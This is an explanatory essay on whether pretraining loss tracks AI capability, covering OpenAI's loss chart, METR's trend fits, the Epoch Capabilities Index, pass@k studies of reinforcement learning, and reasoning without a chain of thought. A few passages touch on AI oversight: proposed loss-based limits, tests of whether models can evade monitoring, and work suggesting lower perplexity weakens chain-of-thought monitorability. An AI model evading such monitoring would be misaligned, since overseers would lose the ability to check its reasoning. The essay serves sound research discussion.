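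Pachocki also matched the mathematical results to a loss of 0.76 after they had appeared. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's response that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He seems to be right about abilities such as original mathematics. Researchers can often forecast a benchmark score from the scores of smaller models trained on the same mixture of text, but for original mathematics they had no such scores to extrapolate from. The forecast for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, as overfeed.news summarises it, doesn't specify any particular ability, so it will be hard to judge whether it came true. Yudkowsky's point makes loss less useful as a warning sign, but it isn't evidence against the idea that small falls in loss matter.

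### The faster fall since February 2026

At METR, Cotra and Denain plotted the losses against the models' release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year before then and about 0.156 nats a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. At the recent rate, loss would take five or six months to fall from 0.76 to the range Pachocki describes, compared with about three years at the earlier rate.

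The factor of seven is uncertain. METR puts it between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

A single line for the earlier years also hides two very different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 nats between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Over the next two years it fell by only another 0.008, to 0.902 for o3, although GPT-4.5 briefly did better. If we ignore the break, loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in roughly four years, an average of about 0.06 nats a year. The recent rate is less than three times that.

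OpenAI may simply have been catching up. Commenting on METR's analysis in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had, as was widely known, failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then trained larger models in quick succession on computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to have proved this but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. It fits the long plateau well, and it would mean that the recent rate may not last, since a company can apply a backlog of research only once.

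Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for a chart of loss against training computation, which would help to separate the effects of larger training runs from those of better methods.

Anthropic's record gives a partial check. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the 2020 study by Henighan and colleagues, published it on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a reply to Pachocki. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the curve runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's most capable internal system. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable, as the Japanese news site oaoage explains in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

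According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This supports part of gw's argument, since it suggests that OpenAI's break was sharp partly because of its earlier delay. But catching up can't explain why Anthropic's loss would also have fallen faster.

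### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR and Kaplan both compared these losses with capability as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). No single benchmark can compare all the models, because GPT-3.5 fails nearly all of the hardest tests and recent models answer nearly everything correctly on the easy ones. Epoch AI therefore combined almost 40 benchmarks into one scale, estimating the difficulty of each benchmark together with the capability of each model. A model scores high if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it.

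The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different tests. In a standard version, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model with C equal to D is expected to score 50%.

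Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Its results on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, give an idea of how much difference a point makes. A version of GPT-5 nano with an ECI of 138.8 solved 8% of the problems, and a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142.0 solved 19%. These results correspond to an a of about 0.3. With that value, a model ten points above this version of GPT-5 mini would be expected to solve about 82%.

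ECI has the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, which would make some models look more capable than they are. Equal distances on the scale also don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability, because the distances depend on ECI's formula.

Anthropic applies Epoch AI's method to about 300 models and adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to third-party notes titled *Epoch AI*. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so Anthropic's version isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

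### Similar losses, different scores

Kaplan used Anthropic's version to show that models with similar losses can have very different scores. Faisal and oaoage both report his figures. The last column of the table adds the public scores from Epoch AI, with 90% intervals, as a check:

| Model | Loss (nats) | Anthropic's version of ECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2 to 130.7) |
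| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9 to 139.4) |

The two versions differ by about two points at most and rank the models in the same order, so the pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's private benchmarks.

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart on Anthropic's version, but their losses differ by only 0.002 nats, which is less than the standard deviation between seeds in the OpenEuroLLM experiment. OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o. Epoch AI finds that the best models without reasoning training improved by about 6 points a year, and at that pace a 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years.

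This is strong evidence that some gains in ability never appear in base-model loss, since OpenAI used reinforcement learning after pretraining to teach o1 and o3 to reason at length. The three losses are so close that the models may share a base model, in which case only the later training would differ, so the comparison doesn't show that two base models with equal loss can differ in ability.

The same pattern is less clear in three Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version. The increase from 130 to 133 could be noise, since the October model's public score has an interval of 129.9 to 138.7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's public score, 141.8, is clearly higher than the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

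GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.026 nats lower than o3's but scored 12 points lower, so ranking finished models by base-model loss can put them in the wrong order. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower limit on a model's ability but no upper limit. GPT-4.5 fits this description because, when it came out, it had the highest public score of any model without reasoning training like o3's.

The same figures also give some support to the claim that small falls in loss matter. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had reasoning training, and GPT-4.5 scored about 9 or 10 points more with a loss only 0.028 nats lower. GPT-4.5 appeared nine months later, so part of that lead probably came from other improvements. At the usual 6 points a year, nine months would add about 5 points, leaving 4 or 5 that might be due to the lower loss. This estimate may be too low, because some of that yearly gain also came from lower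 losses.

Two other pairs differ even more in score. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are also close. Their public scores are far apart:

| Pair with similar loss | Public ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 | 126.2 and 153.3 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 | 137.6 and 158.7 | 21.1 |

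Later training almost certainly accounts for much of the difference in ability between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But the two models are nearly three years apart, and their base models may also differ in ways that the loss on code doesn't reflect. OpenAI would have to give both base models the same later training and test them again to find out whether models that predict code equally well can differ in ability before later training.

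### Why the scores show no matching break

Techkoll reports that neither ECI nor METR's own capability index, MCI, shows a speed-up to match the faster fall in OpenAI's losses. We might expect one if a lower loss made models much more capable. On 5 December, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich published a short note on why scores hadn't risen faster. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports, and they don't necessarily represent its overall view.

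ECI scores had accelerated earlier, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, roughly when developers began to concentrate on reasoning models and reinforcement learning, and estimates that the best score then rose 90% faster than before. It also found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores and a trend two to three times as steep. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year. Loss fell faster two years after that April 2024 change, but scores did not accelerate again.

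If 0.028 nats are worth 4 ECI points, the lower estimate from comparing GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, then a fall of 0.156 nats a year would add roughly 22 points a year, more than the whole observed rise in ECI. The missing break means that either a nat is now worth fewer points than before or some other source of progress slowed down at the same time.

The same pattern appears on a smaller scale between individual models. Loss fell by roughly 0.03 nats between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, about as much as between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, ECI rose by 5.4 points in a little over four months, compared with the 5.1 points expected at the usual rate of 14 a year. The fall in loss therefore brought no obvious extra gain, although the intervals around the two scores are wide enough to hide a modest acceleration.

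The METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Most of the tests behind ECI and MCI let a model write any amount of text before it answers, so a model can score well by trying several approaches and checking its work. Base-model loss doesn't measure how well a model does this.

Suppose model A solves 60% of problems when it has to answer at once and 65% when it can write 10,000 tokens first, while model B solves 50% and 80% respectively. If models with lower base-model loss are better at answering at once, A will have the lower loss, but B will score higher when both can write first. OpenAI's models may have improved mostly at using extra tokens from 2024 to 2025 and mostly at prediction in 2026, in which case their scores could have risen steadily throughout.

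This explanation is plausible, but the METR researchers present it only as a possibility. Someone could test it by having all 13 models answer the same questions without written reasoning. If the explanation is right, those scores should rise faster from early 2026, and the benefit from writing more should grow more slowly than before. If even those scores show no break in trend, there must be another explanation, perhaps the text on which OpenAI measures loss.

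OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores also accelerated at different times. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration in ECI came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores didn't begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted after OpenAI did. If so, Anthropic's faster progress would be another gain from training after pretraining. But Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, so the effects of lower loss and later training are harder to separate for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

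### How reliable the measurements are

OpenAI measured loss only on its own code. Huang and colleagues found that, for open models, loss on code predicts programming scores well but knowledge less well. The choice of text could also explain part of why ECI shows no break. Raschka mentions that developers adjust the amount of code in the training mixture. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on much more code, their loss on code would have fallen faster than their loss on other text, and an index that covers many subjects would have risen less than the chart suggests. Losses on prose, mathematics and scientific papers would show whether this happened.

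The test sample is also small, which OpenAI acknowledges, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. If two models' losses on a single token typically differ by 1 nat in a random direction, chance would typically change the difference between their average losses by 0.03 nats with 1,000 independent tokens and by 0.003 nats with 100,000. In a very small sample, chance could therefore produce the gap of 0.028 nats between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, but it could hardly produce a fall of 0.15 nats. Tokens from the same file aren't independent, so a sample of code needs to be larger than this calculation implies. A small sample may also come from only a few projects, which would make it a poor guide even to OpenAI's other code.

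Tokenizer changes are a more serious problem for the early part of the record. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, GPT-4o used another with a larger vocabulary, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the difference. If the new tokenizer split the code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be equivalent to about 0.96 per new token. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be an improvement of more than 0.05 nats instead of 0.006. In that case, the tokenizer change would explain part of the plateau, and the break in 2026 would be less sharp.

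If OpenAI changed tokenizers again in 2026, the change could have lowered the loss without any real improvement. But to lower it from 0.90 to 0.78 this way, the new tokenizer would have to split the same code into about 15% more tokens, and developers generally want fewer tokens because each one takes computation. OpenAI could remove the doubt by publishing its losses in bits per byte. This problem doesn't affect Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 as long as all four used the same tokenizer.

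Don't Worry About the Vase also reports Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of measurement, which the blog describes as possible but doubtful. A tokenizer change, more code in the training data or an unusual sample could each distort the curve. Anthropic's record makes it less likely that the whole acceleration is an artefact, since Anthropic measured its own models on different code. But the acceleration in Anthropic's record is less clear, so it can't confirm the size of OpenAI's.

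### A limit based on loss

Pachocki wants developers to use loss to slow down together. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan also wants to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight, and he calls loss an excellent research tool, but he objects to relying on it as a limit. He argues that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. According to oaoage, he adds that developers could change the measured loss through how they set up training or format the test. They would also have a reason to use smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Lorica notes that they could use the wait to find better ways to train. Faisal reports that Kaplan would instead track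 a capability score measured after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors inside the companies to check the results. Kaplan's comparison of o3 and GPT-4.5 is a good argument against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal already includes other measurements.

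## What later training adds when loss stays the same

A finished model can improve a great deal while its base model's loss stays the same, as o3 did over GPT-4o. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, while Pachocki thinks later methods mostly harness intelligence the base model already has. Researchers have tried to settle this disagreement by checking whether base models can at least occasionally solve the problems they solve after reinforcement learning.

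### How reinforcement learning raises scores

In the usual method of training on mathematics and programming, a model writes several answers to a problem and a program checks each one. The method then makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. Nobody shows the model a solution, so it has to find one before it can learn from it.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to each problem. If each answer has a 10% chance of being right, at least one of the eight will be right 57% of the time. If the chance is 0.01%, about one group of eight in 1,250 will contain a right answer, and the other groups will have no success to reinforce. This kind of training therefore works best on problems that the base model already solves sometimes.

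Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to reason at length. A model that answers "17 × 24" immediately has to produce 408 without written steps. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it only has to add the two results. Base models sometimes write out steps like this without being trained to, and if their longer solutions succeed more often, reinforcement learning makes such solutions more common. The model may be no better at predicting other people's text, but it uses more computation on each problem.

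### Reliability or new abilities

Yue's team measured what a model can do in many attempts as well as in one. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p in each independent attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

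| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model does much better in a single attempt, but the base model can solve more of the test with enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Llama and Qwen base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%,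 while pass@256 fell.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might get the right number by luck. The researchers therefore read the base model's successful answers to the GSM8K problems it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one answer had correct reasoning. The same crossover appeared on programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing.

The researchers also checked the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions to two competition problems. These solutions had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so the base model could easily have written them. Two problems are a small sample, but the result agrees with the broader finding that the trained models solved almost no problems that the base models couldn't.

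Later studies found similar results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the gain from short training came from better answer formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

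### Evidence that training can extend a model's reach

Other experiments found gains at larger k too. *KARL* (2026) trained agents built on the open model GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, one attempt by the trained model was as good as the best of eight by the original, and the best of two attempts by the trained model beat the best of sixteen by the original. The paper presents this as evidence of abilities that the base model lacked.

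The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. If one attempt by the trained model succeeds as often as eight by the original on every problem, then two attempts succeed as often as sixteen, even if training has only made existing abilities more reliable. The base models in Yue's experiments often needed more than sixteen attempts to match the trained models. *KARL* also reports solutions to problems that the model hadn't solved before, but the base model may occasionally solve those problems too if given more attempts.

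*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that the order of training matters. When researchers first fine-tuned a model on worked solutions and then used reinforcement learning on the same questions, the model became more reliable but solved few additional problems. Applying reinforcement learning directly to a copy saved during pretraining raised both pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, and pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. The paper attributes this difference to the fine-tuned model having already seen the solutions, while the other had to discover its own.

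This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments. Those base models may have seen many worked solutions during pretraining. The number of attempts may also matter, since a trained model can be ahead of its base model at 32 attempts and behind it at 256.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do. A curriculum could help by starting with problems the model sometimes solves and moving on to harder ones as it improves. Training on easier problems might raise the model's success rate on a hard problem from 0.01% to 5%, which would give reinforcement learning more correct answers to reinforce.

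Later training can also include fine-tuning on another model's solutions. Yue and colleagues tested a Qwen model fine-tuned on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they tested. Such fine-tuning can therefore add abilities that the base model didn't show, without changing the loss that developers recorded.

### When reliability amounts to a new ability

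A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which answer is right. Even where a program can check the answers, 200 attempts take far more computation than one. Yue and colleagues tested six reinforcement learning algorithms, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Everyday performance could therefore improve a lot without the model gaining any new ability in their sense.

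Greater reliability on short problems can also let a model complete long tasks that it almost never completed before. Suppose a model must get all ten parts of a task right. A base model that solves each part 30% of the time will complete the whole task about six times in a million attempts. If later training raises its success rate on each part to 90%, it will complete the task 35% of the time. Testing the parts separately with pass@k would show only better reliability, but the base model would almost always fail a test of the whole task, even at k = 256.

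These experiments support Pachocki's view more than the idea that reinforcement learning creates skills from nothing. But they mostly used fairly small open models and problems with short answers. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would make a model surpass its base model. Nobody outside the leading companies can run the same test on the base models behind those companies' best systems.

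### Coverage

If reinforcement learning depends on finding good answers by chance, then a base model should give good answers enough probability to be found. Average loss doesn't guarantee this. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that relates more directly to success after many attempts:

Cov_N = the probability that π(y | x)/π̂(y | x) ≥ N

Here x is a prompt and y is a complete response drawn from the training distribution π. The model gives that response a probability of π̂(y | x). Cov_N is the share of responses the model makes at least N times less probable than they are under π, so a lower value is better. Roughly, these are the responses the model is likely to miss in N attempts.

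Loss depends on the average of the same ratio's natural logarithm. This average is the KL divergence for the whole response, which equals the reducible loss summed over its tokens. Coverage depends on how often the ratio is very large, so two models can have the same average but very different numbers of responses that they almost never produce.

Suppose a test has many problems, each with exactly one correct solution of 100 tokens. Model A gives every solution a probability of 1%. Model B gives half of the solutions a probability of 50% and the other half a probability of 0.02%.

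| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per solution (nats) | 4.605 | 4.605 |
| Average loss per token (nats) | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Problems solved in one attempt | 1% | 25% |
| Problems solved in 1,000 attempts | almost 100% | 59% |
| Cov_1000 | 0% | 50% |

Model B scores far higher when it gets one attempt at each problem, but on half of the problems it would rarely produce a success for reinforcement learning to reinforce. Model A might learn all the problems, given enough attempts. A developer who knew only the average loss couldn't tell the two models apart, and one who also tested them with a single attempt per problem might choose the wrong one for later training.

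Chen and colleagues proved that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. In this method, a model writes N responses and a scoring program picks the best. They say the link between coverage and reinforcement learning is less well understood, although several earlier studies found that a model's best-of-N performance strongly indicated how well it would do after reinforcement learning.

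A low enough loss does guarantee good coverage, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful for long responses:

Cov_N ≤ KL(whole response)/(ln N − 1)

At 0.01 nats of reducible loss per token, N would have to be about 10^44 to guarantee that a model misses at most 10% of 1,000-token responses. Pretraining can do much better. Chen and colleagues proved that it can improve coverage faster than loss, and that coverage need not get worse as responses get longer.

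Expected loss and error rate can differ greatly when one of two possible responses is very rare. If the rare response makes up 0.1% of the data and never appears in the training sample, a model may give it a probability of zero. The model's expected loss is then infinite, but it misses only one response in 1,000.

The researchers also trained models on an artificial task that required reasoning about graphs, or networks of connected points. As training continued, the KL divergence kept falling, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted pass@N about equally well when N was small, but coverage predicted it better when N was large. As problems got longer, the KL divergence rose in proportion to their length, while coverage stayed about the same.

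This experiment shows that the model with the lowest loss isn't always the best starting point for later training. Nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary pretraining, because calculating coverage requires the true probability of each response, which is unknown for real text. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing saved copies of a model in a kind of tournament instead. For problems with checkable answers, a developer can also measure pass@k at large k.

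### Nineteen open models

Experiments with single models show that later training can raise ability at a fixed loss, but not how much this contributes to progress overall. Ivanov estimated its contribution from 19 open-weight reasoning models, with 8 billion to one trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of each base model and fitted the equation

ECI = a − b × loss + 6.9 × release date in years

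where a and b are constants and ECI is the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two models with the same base-model loss, released a year apart, would therefore differ by 6.9 points on average (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). Over the whole 18 months, the difference would be about 10 points, which is a large gain on a test like FrontierMath.

The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, and 6.9 is 52% of that. The equation fitted the scores well (R² = 0.90). Ivanov corrected for differences between tokenizers and measured loss on web pages, code and other material, all newer than the models' training data. The choice of text made little difference to the result, so losses measured on code alone are less likely to be badly misleading, at least for open models. OpenAI may have changed its training mixture in a different way.

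The 52% includes more than the effect of post-training, because release date also reflects better base models at the same loss and developers' closer attention to the benchmarks in the index. If newer models also tend to have lower losses, the effects of date and loss are hard to separate. A high R² doesn't separate them, because it measures how well date and loss together predict scores.

Data from nineteen models are enough to show that scores rose at fixed loss, since even the lower end of the interval is well above zero. The exact rate remains uncertain, especially if some of the models share a base or a developer. Ivanov reports that restricting the analysis to one developer could change the estimate considerably, though the error bars of every version he tried included 52%.

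A straight line over 18 months also can't show whether the gains will continue. They might level off as models approach what a base model can do in hundreds of attempts, or speed up as developers spend more on later training. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 corresponds to about 24 points a year at nearly constant loss, more than three times the rate in Ivanov's data. Much of that gap was probably a one-off jump from a first round of reasoning training, which all 19 of his models had already had. He isn't sure the trend would carry over to the leading closed models, particularly if a limit on loss forced developers to rely on later training alone.

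### Answers without a chain of thought

If loss and later training affect different abilities, loss should be most closely related to what a model can do without written reasoning. A finished model that answers "17 × 24 =" immediately is doing much the same task as a base model that predicts what follows "17 × 24 =" in a text.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that lower base-model perplexity and some changes to a model's design each improve reasoning without a chain of thought. In December, draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) presented further evidence, including a strong correlation between base-model perplexity and what the finished models could do without written reasoning.

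Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of draganover's post, reports a fitted trend which implies that OpenAI's unreleased internal model could, without writing out any reasoning, do tasks that take a person about 25 minutes. The uncertainty range is 15 to 50 minutes. If the trend continues, models would reach hour-long tasks in 2027. A check on 25 open-weight models used their perplexity on one research team's internal code, documents and messages.

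These horizons are uncertain for the same reasons as METR's, and also because outsiders can't always turn off a model's reasoning. According to Barlark, the analysis excluded any Claude model that reasoned in more than 10% of its answers and, for the models it kept, marked answers with reasoning as wrong. This could make some models look less able than they are.

Some of OpenAI's newest models did better than their loss would predict. Barlark reports that GPT-6 Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above a line fitted to earlier models on one benchmark, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 standard deviations above the line on another. OpenAI included the Astra models when fitting its own line, which made them look closer to the trend. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. That would fit the small training experiments in which models that reused their layers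 were better at tracing values at the same loss.

Such large deviations are unlikely to be noise, but they don't directly measure the size of the gain. A deviation of 6.6 standard deviations would be about 13 points if earlier models typically fell 2 points from the line, but only about 3 points if they typically fell half a point from it. A line fitted to earlier models also becomes less reliable when the newer models have much lower losses. The Astra models may differ from their predecessors in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that looping caused the improvement.

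Ability without written reasoning has also grown more slowly than ability with it. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that time horizons without a chain of thought double about once a year, compared with every 182 days reported for software tasks with one. Over three years, that would mean roughly an 8-fold increase without written reasoning and a 64-fold increase with it. The tasks differ, which may explain part of the gap, and some questions tested factual recall instead of reasoning. But the trends diverged only after GPT-4, and Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since then to written reasoning.

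This agrees with the interpretation of OpenAI's loss record in Don't Worry About the Vase, which attributes nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to later training and the move to reasoning models.

### How loss and later training combine

Among models with similar designs and training data, loss closely tracks what they can do in a few steps, such as recalling a fact, understanding a short passage or answering a sum immediately. Later training matters most for tasks with many steps, where a model has to reason at length, notice its mistakes and be right nearly every time. Raschka describes pretraining as supplying knowledge and later training as giving the model access to it. That description fits factual questions better than long proofs, because a base model might know how to do each step of a proof and still almost never finish it.

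The base model also determines which solutions later training can find. Suppose a base model writes a certain correct 1,000-token solution once in 10,000 attempts. If a better base model's loss on that solution is 0.005 nats per token lower, it writes the solution e^5, or about 148, times as often, which is about once in 67 attempts. With eight answers per problem, the chance that at least one is this solution rises from 0.08% to 11%. A difference hardly larger than the noise between training runs could therefore determine whether reinforcement learning has a correct answer to reinforce. But the loss has to be lower on the tokens of that solution, and the average loss on ordinary text can't show whether it is.
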